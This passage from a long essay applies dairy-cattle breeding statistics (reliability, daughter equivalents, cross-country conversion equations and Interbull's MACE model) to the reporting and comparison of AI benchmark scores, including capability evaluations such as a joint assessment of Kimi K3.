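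Farmers can also use bulls with modest reliability if they use several. Purfield, Doyle and colleagues (2025), in *Advancements in genomic evaluations*, put the average reliability of young Irish bulls with genomic proofs at 63%. They recommend that a farmer with 100 cows use eight unrelated bulls equally, which gives the team a reliability of 95%. The 95% follows if the errors in the eight proofs are independent, because averaging them divides each bull's error variance of 0.37σ² by eight, leaving about 0.05σ².

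Using genomic bulls can be worthwhile despite the extra risk on each one. Purfield and colleagues compared seven high-ranking genomic bulls from Ireland's 2011 lists with seven high-ranking bulls that already had daughters. By 2017, the genomic bulls averaged €52 higher on Ireland's profit index.

A company that can divide its work among several AI models could spread its risk in a similar way, though the models' errors may not be independent. If all the models were scored on the same flawed test, averaging their scores won't remove the error it causes. A government institute looking for dangerous capabilities can't use this approach, because an average over eight models doesn't show whether any one of them is dangerous.

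### Effective daughter contributions

The formula assumes that every daughter supplies the same amount of evidence, which is rarely true. Daughters in one herd supply much less than daughters in many herds, because they may share an advantage that has nothing to do with their father's genes. *Derivation, Calculation, and Use of National Animal Model Information* (VanRaden and Wiggans, 1991) describes how the American evaluation dealt with this by measuring all evidence in daughter equivalents. One equivalent is the information from a daughter with one record, an unlimited number of herdmates and a mother of known merit. Knowing the mother's merit removes some of the noise, so *k* for daughter equivalents is 14 instead of 15 at a heritability of 0.25.

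| Daughters in one herd | Daughter equivalents |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 4.1 |
| 100 | 5.9 |

A bull's daughters in a single herd count for at most 6.25 daughter equivalents, no matter how many there are, which gives a reliability of about 0.31. One hundred daughters spread across 100 herds count as 100 equivalents and give 0.88. Relatives also count, and two parents whose merit is almost perfectly known are worth about 14 equivalents, so their son starts with a reliability of about 0.5.

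A raw count can also understate the evidence, as Fikse and Banos (2001) showed with a simulation in *Weighting factors of sire daughter information in international genetic evaluations*. They simulated ten generations of selection in two cattle populations, each with 36,000 cows per generation. Because they had set every animal's true merit, they could check which way of counting daughters worked best.

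The bulls averaged 115 daughters. When each daughter had one lactation, the effective number of daughters was 102 to 109, because evaluators compare a cow with the average of her group, which includes her own record. In a group of ten, she makes up a tenth of that average, so her record counts as nine-tenths of a record. When each daughter had three lactations, the effective number rose to between 183 and 187. Counting lactations would have given 346, but a cow's second lactation resembles her first, so it adds less than another cow's record would. Allowing for what was known about the daughters' mothers raised the effective numbers to around 120 with one lactation and 200 with three.

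Using the wrong count affected the stated reliabilities more than the scores. In the simulation with three lactations per cow, weighting by the raw number of daughters gave an average reliability of 88% instead of the true figure of about 92%. It also overestimated the genetic variance among bulls by nearly 8%. But the bulls' international breeding values changed by less than 1% of a genetic standard deviation. Fikse and Banos expected larger effects in practice, because real countries' methods differ more than the simulated ones and some countries have few bulls in common.

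Interbull switched to effective numbers for yield traits in November 2000, according to the USDA. Powell's *Impact of Improved Weightings on Interbull Reliability Calculations for US bulls* examined a test run from that September, which included 15,193 Holstein bulls with only American data. The correlation between Interbull's reliabilities and the American ones rose from 0.919 to 0.996 with the new method. Under either method, Interbull's milk values differed from the American ones by an average of only 10 pounds.

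Since countries already publish reliabilities, Interbull could in principle have worked backwards from those to an effective number. Fikse and Banos give three objections:

- National reliabilities include evidence from a bull's relatives. Interbull adds the pedigree itself, so it would count that evidence twice.
- Reliabilities near 1 barely distinguish between bulls. With a heritability of 0.30, a published figure of 99% could mean anything from about 810 to 2,450 daughters after rounding.
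- Countries calculate reliabilities in different ways. A 1999 simulation by Fikse and Sullivan found that biases in national reliabilities seriously distort weights derived from them.

The last objection applies to AI too. One evaluator's margin of error may include the uncertainty from the choice of items, while another's includes only the variation between repeated runs of the same items. Weighting scores by the published margins would then give too much weight to the second evaluator, whose margin leaves out a source of error. It would be safer for evaluators to share the number of items, how they are grouped and the result on each item, so that one body can calculate all the weights in the same way.

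### Applying the formula to AI models

The same formula works for AI models if test items take the place of daughters. The constant *k* becomes the variance of a single item's result divided by the variance of true accuracy between models. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose true accuracy has a standard deviation of 8 percentage points between models, and a single item's result has a standard deviation of 45 points, as for a model that gets about 72% of items right. Then *k* = 45²/8² = 31.6, so a test with 41 items has a reliability of 0.56 and one with 285 items has a reliability of 0.90.

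A model that scores 16 points above average on the 41-item test is therefore probably only about 9 points better than average. If it got the same result on 285 items, the best estimate would be about 14 points.

Reliability depends heavily on which models are being compared:

| Standard deviation between models | *k* | Reliability, 41 items | Reliability, 285 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points (close rivals) | 225 | 0.15 | 0.56 |
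| 8 points | 31.6 | 0.56 | 0.90 |
| 20 points (old and new models together) | 5.1 | 0.89 | 0.98 |

In every row, the standard error is 7.0 points for 41 items and 2.7 points for 285. An evaluator could therefore make a test look more reliable, without reducing its standard error, just by adding some very weak models to the comparison. Breeders avoid this by convention. They calculate reliability with the variance of an unselected population, as VanRaden and Wiggans did, even though the bulls on sale are a selected group. AI has no agreed reference population, and new models would soon make one out of date, so evaluators should always name the set of models they used to calculate reliability.

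Rankings are also more reliable when models take the same items. Part of the 45-point standard deviation comes from some items being harder than others, which affects every model that takes them. If difficulty common to all models accounts for half of an item's variance, *k* falls from 31.6 to 15.8 for ranking models on the same items, and the reliability of the 41-item test rises from 0.56 to 0.72. Bull evaluators can't get this increase, and neither can AI labs that use different items.

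A drawback of sharing items is that every model's score depends on the same selection. If the selection happens to favour one developer's way of training, all that developer's models will benefit, and testing more models won't reveal the problem.

Items from a single source are like a bull's daughters in a single herd. A hundred tasks about one piece of software may share some quirk that suits a particular model, so they probably give less evidence about hacking in general than a hundred tasks about different software. Repeated attempts at an item are like a cow's later lactations. Five attempts at each of 41 items produce 205 results, but if the model nearly always does the same thing on a given item, those results predict its performance on new items little better than 41 would.

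To decide how much to discount such evidence, we need to estimate where the variation comes from. *AI Cartography* (2026) sets out a model for public leaderboards that splits the variance of scores into parts for the benchmark, the model's architecture, the contributor who submitted the score, decisions about deployment and tuning, and the interactions between these. If much of the variance came from the contributors, adding test items would do little to make scores from different labs comparable.

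### Benchmark and generalized accuracy

An evaluator has to decide what a score should estimate before calculating its margin of error. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish two possibilities in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3). Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the fixed set of questions in a test, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all similar questions.

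Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy need different margins of error. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, explains that the usual standard error is valid for generalized accuracy but gives intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy. As a result, two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. One model is better on the benchmark's questions, but there are too few of them to tell whether it would be better on others.

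Breeders nearly always want the generalized figure, because they buy semen based on how a bull's future daughters are likely to perform. AI evaluators may want benchmark accuracy, to check that two labs have set up the same test in the same way, or generalized accuracy, to learn how good a model is at science. Generalized accuracy is harder to define for AI models than for bulls, because a bull's future daughters are a clear group, while "questions similar to those" depends on what counts as similar.

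Keller and colleagues estimate generalized accuracy with generalized linear mixed models. In the basic version, the log of the odds that an AI model answers a question correctly is the sum of a term for the model's ability and a term for the question. The method treats the question terms as random draws from a distribution, much as a sire evaluation treats bulls' genetic merits. The researchers tested it on simulated data and on results from 22 leading AI models on three tests: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in many languages). Its estimates were similar to simple averages, but its intervals were narrower. The extra precision depends on additional assumptions, some of which evaluators can check against the data.

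The method also estimates how hard each question is. On GPQA-Diamond, chemistry questions were the hardest for the 22 models, and the question writers' difficulty labels had little relation to how hard the questions were for the models. Evaluators who split a test into a tuning part and a scoring part should therefore not rely on those labels to make the two parts equally hard.

Repeated attempts help more on some tasks than on others. Some of the models averaged roughly 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about small tables of data and the other about judging whether logical arguments are valid. Their scores on the table task varied less between attempts at the same question, but more from one question to another, than their scores on the argument task. To get a more precise score on the table task, an evaluator should mainly add questions, whereas repeated attempts would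 help more on the argument task.

### Estimating ability from a few expensive tasks

Adding items isn't always affordable. One task in some agent tests can cost hundreds of dollars in tokens, according to *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025). The paper's method, developed at the UK AI Security Institute, is meant to work even with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation. As a rule of thumb, the paper says, standard *t*-tests need at least 20 to 30 in each group.

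HiBayES uses the same kind of regression as Keller and colleagues, but in a multilevel Bayesian form. Attempts belong to items, items to subdomains such as a type of programming, and subdomains to domains such as reasoning. The method estimates all the levels together and shares information between them, so a low score on one reasoning test lowers the estimate for another. This matters most where there are few results. Sire evaluation similarly shrinks a bull's estimate toward the average of his group.

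The output is a range of plausible values with probabilities attached, which is useful when a rule sets a threshold. Luettgau and colleagues imagine a rule under which a model becomes a concern once it answers 25% of a test correctly. Calling a model that scores 24.9% harmless and one that scores 25.1% risky would make little sense. An evaluator can instead base the rule on the estimated probability that a model's true score is above 25%.

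But with so few data points, the answer depends heavily on how much the method assumes models vary. Suppose earlier models averaged 30% on a set of tasks, and a new one solves 6 out of 10. With the illustrative standard deviations above (8 points between models and 45 per item), the reliability is 0.24, so the estimate shrinks from 60% to 37%, and the chance that the model's true accuracy exceeds 50% is about 3%. If the standard deviation between models is 20 points instead, the estimate is 50% and that chance is about one half.

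Breeders rarely face this problem as severely, because they estimate heritability from very large numbers of cows. An AI evaluator may have only a dozen earlier models to work from. If a new model comes from a different generation, shrinking its score toward the old average could hide a real jump in ability. For dangerous capabilities, evaluators would be wise to report the raw result too, and to show how the estimate changes under different assumptions.

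### The interval for Kimi K3

The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 gave it a score based on less evidence than the other models' scores. UK AISI and CAISI combine results from several tests into one overall cyber score, using an approach inspired by item response theory. A rise of 400 points on that scale means ten times the odds of solving a task. Because of how Kimi K3 was hosted, they could run only a selection of tests on it, and its overall score came from ExploitBench alone, which has 41 tasks. The other models' scores drew on more tasks from more areas of hacking, so Kimi K3's score has a wider confidence interval.

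The wider interval makes little difference to the main comparison. Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious outcome, in which an attacker can run any program on the target. The leading models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. With no successes in 41 tasks, Kimi K3's true success rate on similar tasks could be as high as about 7%, which is still far below the leading models' rate. The uncertainty matters more for comparing Kimi K3 with GLM-5.2, because their ExploitBench scores were much closer.

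Even the wider interval may be too narrow for an estimate of Kimi K3's general hacking ability. All 41 tasks involve V8, the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser, so they are like 41 daughters of one bull in a single herd. If Kimi K3 is unusually good or bad at attacking V8, a calculation that treats the tasks as independent evidence of overall hacking ability won't account for this.

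The institutes ran one other kind of test, an attack on a simulated company network with about 20 computers. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. A standard 95% interval for that success rate runs from about 2% to 40%, but it applies only to this network, just as an average over ten lactations from one cow applies only to that cow.

### Errors that no interval covers

The simulated network had no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a deliberately built route for the attack. A thousand attempts would measure very precisely how well Kimi K3 attacks this network, but not how well it could attack a well-defended company. Princeton University's researchers point to a growing number of field reports that agents perform differently in use than on benchmarks.

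Weak elicitation causes a similar problem, as the gap between the British and American reading scores for Llama 3.1 showed. Adding more items would barely help. If a poor prompt lowers a model's score by 9 points and chance adds an error with a standard deviation of 2.7, the typical total error is √(9² + 2.7²), or 9.4 points. Using four times as many items would halve the error due to chance but reduce the total only to 9.1.

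Dairy proofs also have errors of this kind. Cowsmo notes that genomic evaluations tend to overestimate young bulls somewhat, so their true values are more likely to fall in the lower half of the published range.

An evaluator can account for some of these errors by deliberately varying the test conditions. For instance, HiBayES can include the scaffold as a factor in the score, so an institute that has tried several scaffolds can estimate how much the choice matters. No statistical method can estimate the effect of a better scaffold that nobody has tried. The evaluator can often still say which direction an error probably goes, since weak elicitation makes a score too low and training on the test items makes it too high.

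### A minimum reporting line

Dairy breeders have rules for what must appear beside a bull's score, even in an advertisement. A British code described by The Bullvine requires the date, the source, the genetic base, the reliability and whether the bull has daughters yet. The Bullvine's *Canadian Dairy Industry Publishing Code of Ethics* also requires the source, date and reliability. ICAR asks for more in official publications, including how the bull's daughters are spread across herds (for example, the highest percentage in any one herd).

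AI evaluators could attach a similar line to every score, wherever it appears, and leave the full settings to the report. Here is an invented example:

> Model X (version of 3 March 2026) scored 62% on version 2 of Test Y when Institute Z tested it in June 2026. The test had 120 items, with at most 30% from any one source. The model had 5 attempts at each item and a budget of 2 million tokens per attempt. The 95% interval is 60–64% for these items and 54–70% for similar items. Reliability is 0.79 among 15 models (standard deviation 8 points). The prompt was not tuned, so the score is probably too low.

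The two intervals are for benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy, and comparing them shows that most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of items. The share of items from one source corresponds to ICAR's highest percentage of a bull's daughters in one herd. The final sentence gives information that the intervals can't.

If there is no room for all of this, the reliability is the easiest part to drop, because readers can calculate it from the wider interval and the spread of true scores among the models they care about. The wider interval implies a standard error of about 4.1 points. For close rivals whose true scores have a standard deviation of only 3 points, the reliability would be 3²/(3² + 4.1²), or 0.35, instead of 0.79.

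## Converting scores between two evaluators with shared models

If two evaluators have tested some of the same models, they can use those models to translate the rest of their scores. Before 1995, dairy breeders translated bulls' scores like this, using a conversion equation:

importing-country score = *a* + *b* × exporting-country score

The formula that converted an American protein score of 20 into a German score of 33.8 has this form, with *a* = 21.00 and *b* = 0.64. Breeders estimated *a* and *b* from bulls with proofs in both countries, then applied the equation to bulls with a proof only in the exporting country.

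### How breeders fitted the equation

Interbull asked for at least 20 shared bulls born in the last ten years with complete data. Each needed a reliability of at least 75% and daughters in at least 20 herds. *Direct and Indirect Conversion of Bull Evaluations for Yield Traits Between Countries* (Powell and Sieber) also lists a correlation of at least 0.75 between the two countries' scores as a condition. *Factors Affecting Calculation and Use of Conversion Equations for Genetic Merit* (Powell, Wiggans and VanRaden, 1994) attributes the age limit to differences in how fully countries account for genetic improvement over time. With fewer than 20 bulls, breeders were to calculate the slope *b* from the spread of scores in the two whole populations and use the shared bulls only for *a*. This seems sensible, because a few bulls can show that one country's scores run higher but are weak evidence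 about the slope.

Ordinary least squares, the usual way to fit a line, makes the slope too small here because the importing country has shrunk its scores toward the average, so they vary less than true merit does. If every shared bull had a reliability of 0.80 there, the slope would be 20% too low. Interbull approved two corrections, named after the researchers Wilmink and Goddard. Wilmink's method multiplies each exporting-country score's distance from the average by the bull's reliability in the importing country before fitting the line. Goddard's method instead undoes the shrinkage in the importing-country score.

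Powell and Sieber tested these methods by fitting an equation on half of the shared bulls and applying it to the other half. For American bulls in Italy, the gap between predicted and actual milk scores had a standard deviation of 225 to 227 kg, depending on the method. Even a line fitted and tested on the same bulls gave 224 kg, so nearly all the error came from the bulls' records rather than the choice of method. The method mattered more for the top bulls. Wilmink's method overestimated the best American bulls' scores in Mexico by an average of 96 kg, Goddard's by 29 kg and least squares by 20 kg. Least squares may have done well partly because the test compared predictions with the importing country's shrunken scores, which are what least squares predicts.

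A conversion equation works in only one direction, so rearranging it to convert scores back would give the wrong answer. France still publishes a separate equation for each direction. Idele's *Formules de conversion de l'etranger vers la France* (2025) converts an American Holstein milk score of 1,000 to a French score of 1,045, but the equation for the opposite direction converts 1,045 to an American score of 669. The second conversion doesn't return the original 1,000 because each equation predicts an average, and predictions lie closer to the overall average than the scores they start from.

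A converted score is also less reliable than the original. ICBF's *Conversion Equations* tells suppliers to multiply the foreign reliability by the square of the genetic correlation with Ireland. That correlation is 0.88 for the United States, so an American bull's reliability of 90% at home becomes about 70% in Ireland. Interbull's formula also included a factor for errors in the conversion equation. But of the 16 countries that answered a survey by Powell and colleagues, six calculated no reliability for converted scores and five copied the foreign figure.

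### An AI example in log-odds

Because percentages stop at 100, a straight line fits the scores better when they are converted to log-odds. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of failure, so 50% becomes 0, 73% becomes about 1 and 88% becomes about 2. On CAISI's scale for overall capability, one unit of log-odds is about 180 points.

Suppose evaluators A and B have both tested five anchor models, with these invented results:

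| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator A | −1.0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Evaluator B | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.3 |

The anchor models average 0 on A's test and 0.5 on B's. To get the slope, we multiply each model's distance from A's average by its distance from B's average, add up the results (1.85) and divide by the sum of the squared distances on A (2.5). This gives a slope of 0.74, so the equation is B = 0.5 + 0.74A. B's test is easier for the average anchor model but separates the models less.

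If a new model scores 2.0 with A, its score converts to 1.98 with B, or about 88%. The anchors lie very close to the line, but there are only five of them and the new model is well outside their range. The 95% interval for its score with B is 1.66 to 2.30, or 84% to 91%. In log-odds, this interval is about one and a half times as wide as it would be for a model that scores 0 with A. Twenty anchors with the same spread and scatter would roughly halve its width.

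That interval also assumes that the line stays straight beyond the best anchor. If 10% of B's answer keys were wrong, even an excellent model would be unlikely to score above 90%, or 2.2 in log-odds, and the true relationship would probably already be bending at 1.98. Breeders had a milder form of this problem. Weigel and Powell (2000) note in *Retrospective Analysis of the Accuracy of Conversion Equations and Multiple-Trait, Across-Country Evaluations* that elite bulls' scores may exceed the range of the data behind an equation. With AI, scores beyond that range are the normal case, because people are usually most interested in the newest and strongest models.

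Noise in A's scores flattens the slope. Suppose A's test had only about 40 questions, and chance changed its five scores to −0.7, −0.9, 0.2, 0.1 and 1.3, while B's stayed the same. These errors average zero and are uncorrelated with the models' true scores, but the slope still falls from 0.74 to 0.63, because the noise spreads out A's scores without spreading out B's. The new model's score would then convert to 1.76 instead of 1.98. On average, noise multiplies the slope by the reliability of A's scores among the anchors, which is about 0.82 here.

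The flatter line is still right on average for similar models that A tests with the same 40 questions. But it predicts too low a score for a strong model that A has tested with a thousand questions, because luck explains less of that model's high score. One remedy is to shrink each of A's scores according to its reliability, both before fitting the line and before converting. Breeders don't need this step, because the exporting country has already shrunk its proofs. They instead have to correct for shrinkage in the importing country's scores, a correction that isn't needed when B reports raw results.

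Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) have already made a conversion of this kind for AI in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They gave each model a general capability score and converted it to METR's time horizon, using models that had both figures. They fitted a line to about 60% of these models and checked it on the rest, where it explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. The line converts GPT-4's score of 1.60 to about 4 minutes and GPT-5's score of 2.65 to about 3 hours. Extending both the trend in scores and the conversion to October 2028 gives a horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks.

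### Six faults and their AI counterparts

Conversion equations have six well-known faults, most of which would affect AI evaluators too.

Conversions between two countries use only the bulls proven in both, and there may be few of them. AI evaluations can also have few models in common. Of the 38 benchmarks that Ho and colleagues examined, 20 shared fewer than five models with METR's data. FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, predicted time horizons better than the general score did, explaining 97% of the variation. But it shared only about ten models with METR's data, and the researchers warn that a fit this good is much easier to get by chance with so few.

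The equations also ignore relatives, although a bull's brothers provide some evidence about him. French researchers estimated intercepts from full brothers tested in France and the United States. AI model families are a poor substitute for pedigrees. Evaluators should still be careful when counting anchors, because one model run at three levels of reasoning effort probably provides much less evidence than three separate models.

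An equation between two countries also leaves out evidence from a third. If two countries share no bulls, breeders can chain two equations through a country that shares bulls with both. Powell and Sieber converted American milk scores to Dutch ones through Canada. An American score of 1,000 kg became 2,005 kg by this route and 1,894 kg by the direct equation. For Italy, the indirect route was much worse, overestimating the bulls by about 200 kg on average. AI evaluators could chain equations too, but errors in the two equations can add up. A joint model of all the evaluators would use these indirect links more fully.

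Preferential treatment is a different fault because it biases the scores themselves. If imported bulls' daughters get better care, the importing country overrates the shared bulls, which raises the intercept and makes every converted bull look too good. Unequal elicitation has the same effect in AI. If B tunes its prompts carefully for the famous models used as anchors but not for later ones, the equation will predict scores that later models don't reach. Powell and colleagues also point out that a correct equation can look wrong, because an imported bull whose daughters get special care will eventually score higher locally than the equation predicted.

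The shared bulls are also highly selected, because breeders export semen from their best bulls, and this can distort the slope. Powell and colleagues compared equations for converting Canadian milk scores to American ones. One Canadian point converted to 54.8 kg on the American scale for bulls first tested in Canada, but only 48.3 kg for bulls first tested in the United States. Breeders had chosen the second group largely for high American scores, so these scores varied less than they would in an unselected group. The same problem would arise in AI if an evaluator published results only for models that did well on its own test. Choosing anchors by their scores with A is less harmful when converting from A to B, because it narrows the range of scores but doesn't bias the slope.

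Finally, a conversion equation can't change the ranking of bulls from the same country. A low genetic correlation makes the slope flatter, but the American bull with the highest American score will still have the highest converted score for Germany among American bulls. A single equation would also keep AI models in the order evaluator A ranked them, so if B's tools suit one developer's models particularly well, the converted scores won't show it.

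Despite these faults, the equations predicted fairly well. Weigel and Powell took 632 cases in which one of six countries first scored a foreign bull between 1995 and 1999, and compared those scores with conversions from January 1995 data. The correlations averaged about 0.80. MACE avoids several of the faults, but its correlations were almost identical. Weigel and Powell attribute this to both methods depending mainly on the same few bulls with daughters in both countries, while relatives add little. If that applies to AI too, evaluators would gain more from testing additional shared models than from refining the statistics. It is also easier for evaluators to add shared models than for breeders to add shared bulls.

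### Choosing anchor models

An anchor should be a fixed version of a model, preferably one with open weights. A closed model can also be an anchor, but its developer may change or withdraw it, so evaluators shouldn't rely on closed models alone.

The anchors need to cover a wide range of ability. In the example above, errors typical of a 40-question test cut the slope by about 15%. If the five models' true scores had been half as far apart, errors of the same size would have cut it by nearly half on average. At least one anchor should be about as capable as the models whose scores are being converted, so evaluators will need to add anchors as AI improves. Models that score close to 0% or 100% with either evaluator are poor anchors, because a few questions can greatly change their log-odds.

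Anchors should also come from several developers. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models tended to do better on SWE-Bench Verified than their general capability predicted, while some Gemini models did worse. On GeoBench, a test that includes images, the pattern reversed. An equation for converting general capability to SWE-Bench Verified scores would therefore overestimate the scores of those Gemini models if all the anchors were Claude models.

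To avoid selection, evaluators could choose anchors before they see the results. Interbull (2001) encouraged countries to test young bulls jointly, so that several countries would score the same bull at about the same time. AI institutes could similarly agree in advance to test the same models when they come out.

Conversion equations also go out of date. Powell, Wiggans and Sieber (1997), in *Consistency of International Genetic Evaluations of Holstein Bulls*, fitted separate equations for bulls born in each year from 1980 to 1990. The slope for converting German protein scores to American ones hardly changed over that period, but the intercept rose from −16.4 to −9.3 kg. A German bull born in 1990 therefore had a converted score about 7 kg higher than one born in 1980 with the same German score. This may be partly because crossing with European cattle initially made American bulls look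 better than they were, an effect that faded as the populations became more alike.

An equation that converts A's scores to B's could become less accurate over time if newer AI models had trained on A's public questions but not on B's private ones. Those models would do worse with B than the old anchors suggest, and adding recent anchors should reveal this. Retesting the old anchors shows whether testing conditions have changed, and is a cleaner check than any available for bulls. An anchor's weights don't change, so if its score with one evaluator moves by more than chance, something in that evaluator's protocol or in the way the model is served has changed.

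### Shared models and shared questions

Exam boards have a similar problem when they set a new version of an exam each year. They make the versions comparable through test equating, which often relies on shared questions because few candidates sit both versions and those who do may have learned something in between. A fixed AI model can take both tests without getting tired or, if each test starts afresh, remembering the first. Shared test-takers are therefore more practical in AI than in schools.

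In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) used shared models to link questions from five public benchmarks. They split each benchmark into sets of at least 100 questions and estimated the questions' difficulty separately for each set, using item response theory, which estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions on one scale. Each set therefore had its own base and scale. Because all the models had answered every question, they could align the sets with the mean-sigma method, which matches averages and standard deviations.

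For the five anchors above, the mean-sigma slope is the ratio of the two standard deviations, which is also 0.74. The International Dairy Federation recommended using the ratio of standard deviations for bulls in 1981. The same line converts scores in both directions, so it suits evaluators who want to compare two published scales. Regression is better for predicting a particular model's score with B.

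Li and colleagues took all their data from one leaderboard, so they were linking sets of questions, not different protocols. When protocols differ, shared questions alone aren't enough. Suppose A's models average 60% and B's models average 70% on the same questions. B may have tested better models or used a more generous protocol. We can tell which if both evaluators have tested the same model.

Shared questions must also stay equally difficult. A leaked question becomes easier for models trained after the leak, and a translated one may be harder than the original. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) examines whether estimates of difficulty hold across languages. Li and colleagues found that their estimates carried over reasonably well to newer models and to model families left out of the fitting. This is encouraging for evaluators that use one protocol.

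Where possible, evaluators should share both anchor models and questions. Testing the anchor models shows the effect of the protocol, and giving them the same questions removes much of the noise from different question selections. An evaluator that must keep its questions secret can still test the anchor models and publish their scores.

### Why not simply retest the model?

An obvious objection to converting scores is that B could just run the new model itself. That may take days, whereas retesting a bull abroad takes years because his daughters have to be born, grow up and produce milk. If the model is open-weight and the test is affordable, retesting is usually the better choice. Breeders also prefer a direct score when they have one. *Proof run documentation*, from Britain's farming levy board AHDB, describes conversions as only an estimate and recommends using official British figures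 where possible.

But retesting isn't always possible. A developer may give one institute access to a version without safeguards and refuse others. The questions may be secret, so only one evaluator can run the test. According to the website Live in the Future, CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro on its own PortBench and on semi-private questions from ARC-AGI-2. A developer that wants to know how its next model would do on such a test has to ask CAISI or convert from other scores. Long agent tasks can also cost too much to repeat for every model. Once a company withdraws a closed model, outsiders have only its old scores. Evaluators then need conversions even within their own records, to compare those scores with results from a newer protocol.

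If B can run only a short retest, the result may be less precise than a conversion. In the example above, the converted score of 1.98 has a standard error of about 0.10, while a direct test of the same model on 41 questions would have a standard error of almost 0.5. But the conversion's standard error leaves out the risk that the relationship between the two sets of scores is not linear, or that B's protocol suits this model unusually badly. A short retest would therefore work best as a check on the conversion. If the model scored 0.5 instead of about 2 on those 41 questions, chance would be unlikely to explain the gap, and B should stop relying on the conversion for that model.

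An older direct score can also be better than a newer converted one. In their 1997 study, Powell and colleagues looked at bulls whose number of daughters had grown by at least half since the last international evaluation. For Dutch bulls, the old international milk scores differed from the next ones by an average of 71 kg, while conversions of the new national scores differed by 114 kg. For German bulls, the conversions were slightly closer, at 131 kg compared with 151 kg for the old scores. If B tested a model six months ago and A has since tested it more thoroughly, B shouldn't assume that A's converted score will better predict the model's score in B's next test.

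## Combining many evaluators in one statistical model

A conversion equation links two countries in one direction. Nine countries need 72 of them, and each one ignores a bull's daughters in the other seven countries. In 1985 Larry Schaeffer, a geneticist at the University of Guelph in Canada, proposed a single model for all the countries at once, which also used the family relationships among the bulls. But it gave each bull only one international value, so every country got the same ranking. According to *Prospects of performing multiple-country comparison of dairy sires for countries not participating* (Torsell, 2007), this drew criticism. Schaeffer's 1994 version, MACE, treats milk yield in France and in Canada as two correlated traits, so a bull can rank differently in each country. Breeders still use it. According to CDCB's *December 2025 Evaluation Changes* (2025), MACE results are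 now available on the first day of each American genomic evaluation.

### The steps of a MACE run

The Interbull Centre works through one trait at a time:

1. Collect the national values. Each country sends its bulls' breeding values, the effective number of daughters behind each one, and the heritability it assumes. The Centre checks the files for errors and builds a worldwide pedigree in which every bull has one identity number.
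2. Deregress the values, which means undoing the shrinkage that each country applied.
3. Weight each deregressed value by its effective number of daughters.
4. Estimate the genetic correlation between each pair of countries. When Torsell was writing, the Centre did this only in its two test runs a year and ran the evaluation itself four times a year.
5. Solve one large set of equations for all the bulls and countries together.
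6. Return every bull's value to each country on that country's own base and scale. The countries then rank the bulls and publish the results.

For one bull in one country, the model is:

deregressed value = country mean + group effect + sire effect + error

In symbols, this is *y* = *c* + *g* + *s* + *e*. The country mean, *c*, accounts for the country's base. The error, *e*, comes mostly from chance in which daughters the bull had, and its variance falls as the effective number of daughters rises. The bull's estimated merit is *g* + *s*.

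The group effect, *g*, accounts for unrecorded ancestors. The model pulls estimates toward an average, and without groups it would pull a bull with unknown parents toward the same average whether he was born in 1975 or 2015. Interbull therefore groups unknown parents by country of origin, year of birth and role in breeding (such as fathers of bulls or mothers of cows), and each group has its own average.

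The sire effect, *s*, is the rest of the bull's merit. Every bull has one in every country, including countries where he has no daughters. One bull's effects in two countries correlate at the genetic correlation between those countries, and related bulls' effects correlate according to how closely the bulls are related. If the genetic correlation between Canada and France is 0.90, a bull's effect in Canada and his son's effect in France correlate at half that, 0.45. A Canadian cow's milk record can therefore slightly change the estimate for her half-brother in France, who has no daughters in Canada.

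### Undoing the shrinkage

Suppose two bulls both have a national value of +400 kg of milk. The first has 20 daughters and a reliability of 0.62, and the second has 100 daughters and a reliability of 0.89. If their parents were average, their country got these values by multiplying each bull's daughter-based result by his reliability. Dividing by the reliability recovers the original results, about 647 kg for the first bull and 449 kg for the second. The first bull's daughters did much better, but there were fewer of them.

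If Interbull put the first bull's published +400 kg into its model instead, the model would shrink it a second time, to about +247 kg, without any new evidence. Starting from 647 kg, the model shrinks the figure once and returns +400 kg.

Parents complicate this, because a national value also includes what the country knew about them. VanRaden and Sullivan (2010), in *International genomic evaluation methods for dairy cattle*, give an approximate formula:

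deregressed value = parent average + (breeding value − parent average) / reliability from daughters

If the first bull's parents averaged +200 kg, his deregressed value would be 523 kg instead of 647 kg, because his parents' merit would account for part of his +400 kg. In practice, the Centre deregresses the values of all of a country's bulls together, using the whole pedigree.

When Interbull uses the same pedigree and groups to deregress the values as it later uses in MACE, the process is reversible. A bull with no foreign information, either from his own daughters or from relatives, gets exactly his national value back on his own country's scale. This probably makes it easier for countries to accept the results, because when a bull's international value differs from his national one, his country can attribute the change to foreign evidence and not to Interbull's arithmetic.

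### A worked example with five bulls

*MACE model*, a software guide from Finland's natural resources institute (Luke), reproduces a small example from Schaeffer's 1994 paper, including all inputs and solutions. The example evaluates protein yield for five bulls with daughters in one or both of two countries. True merit has a standard deviation of 10 in country 1 and about 2.2 in country 2, and the genetic correlation between the two countries is 0.89.

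| Bull | Country 1: daughters, average | Country 2: daughters, average | Estimate, country 1 scale | Estimate, country 2 scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10, +56 | 100, +9 | +31.1 | +7.0 |
| 2 | 20, −23 | none | −26.5 | −6.0 |
| 3 | 50, +8 | none | −2.4 | −0.5 |
| 4 | none | 40, +3 | +4.3 | +1.1 |
| 5 | none | 20, −11 | −29.2 | −7.1 |

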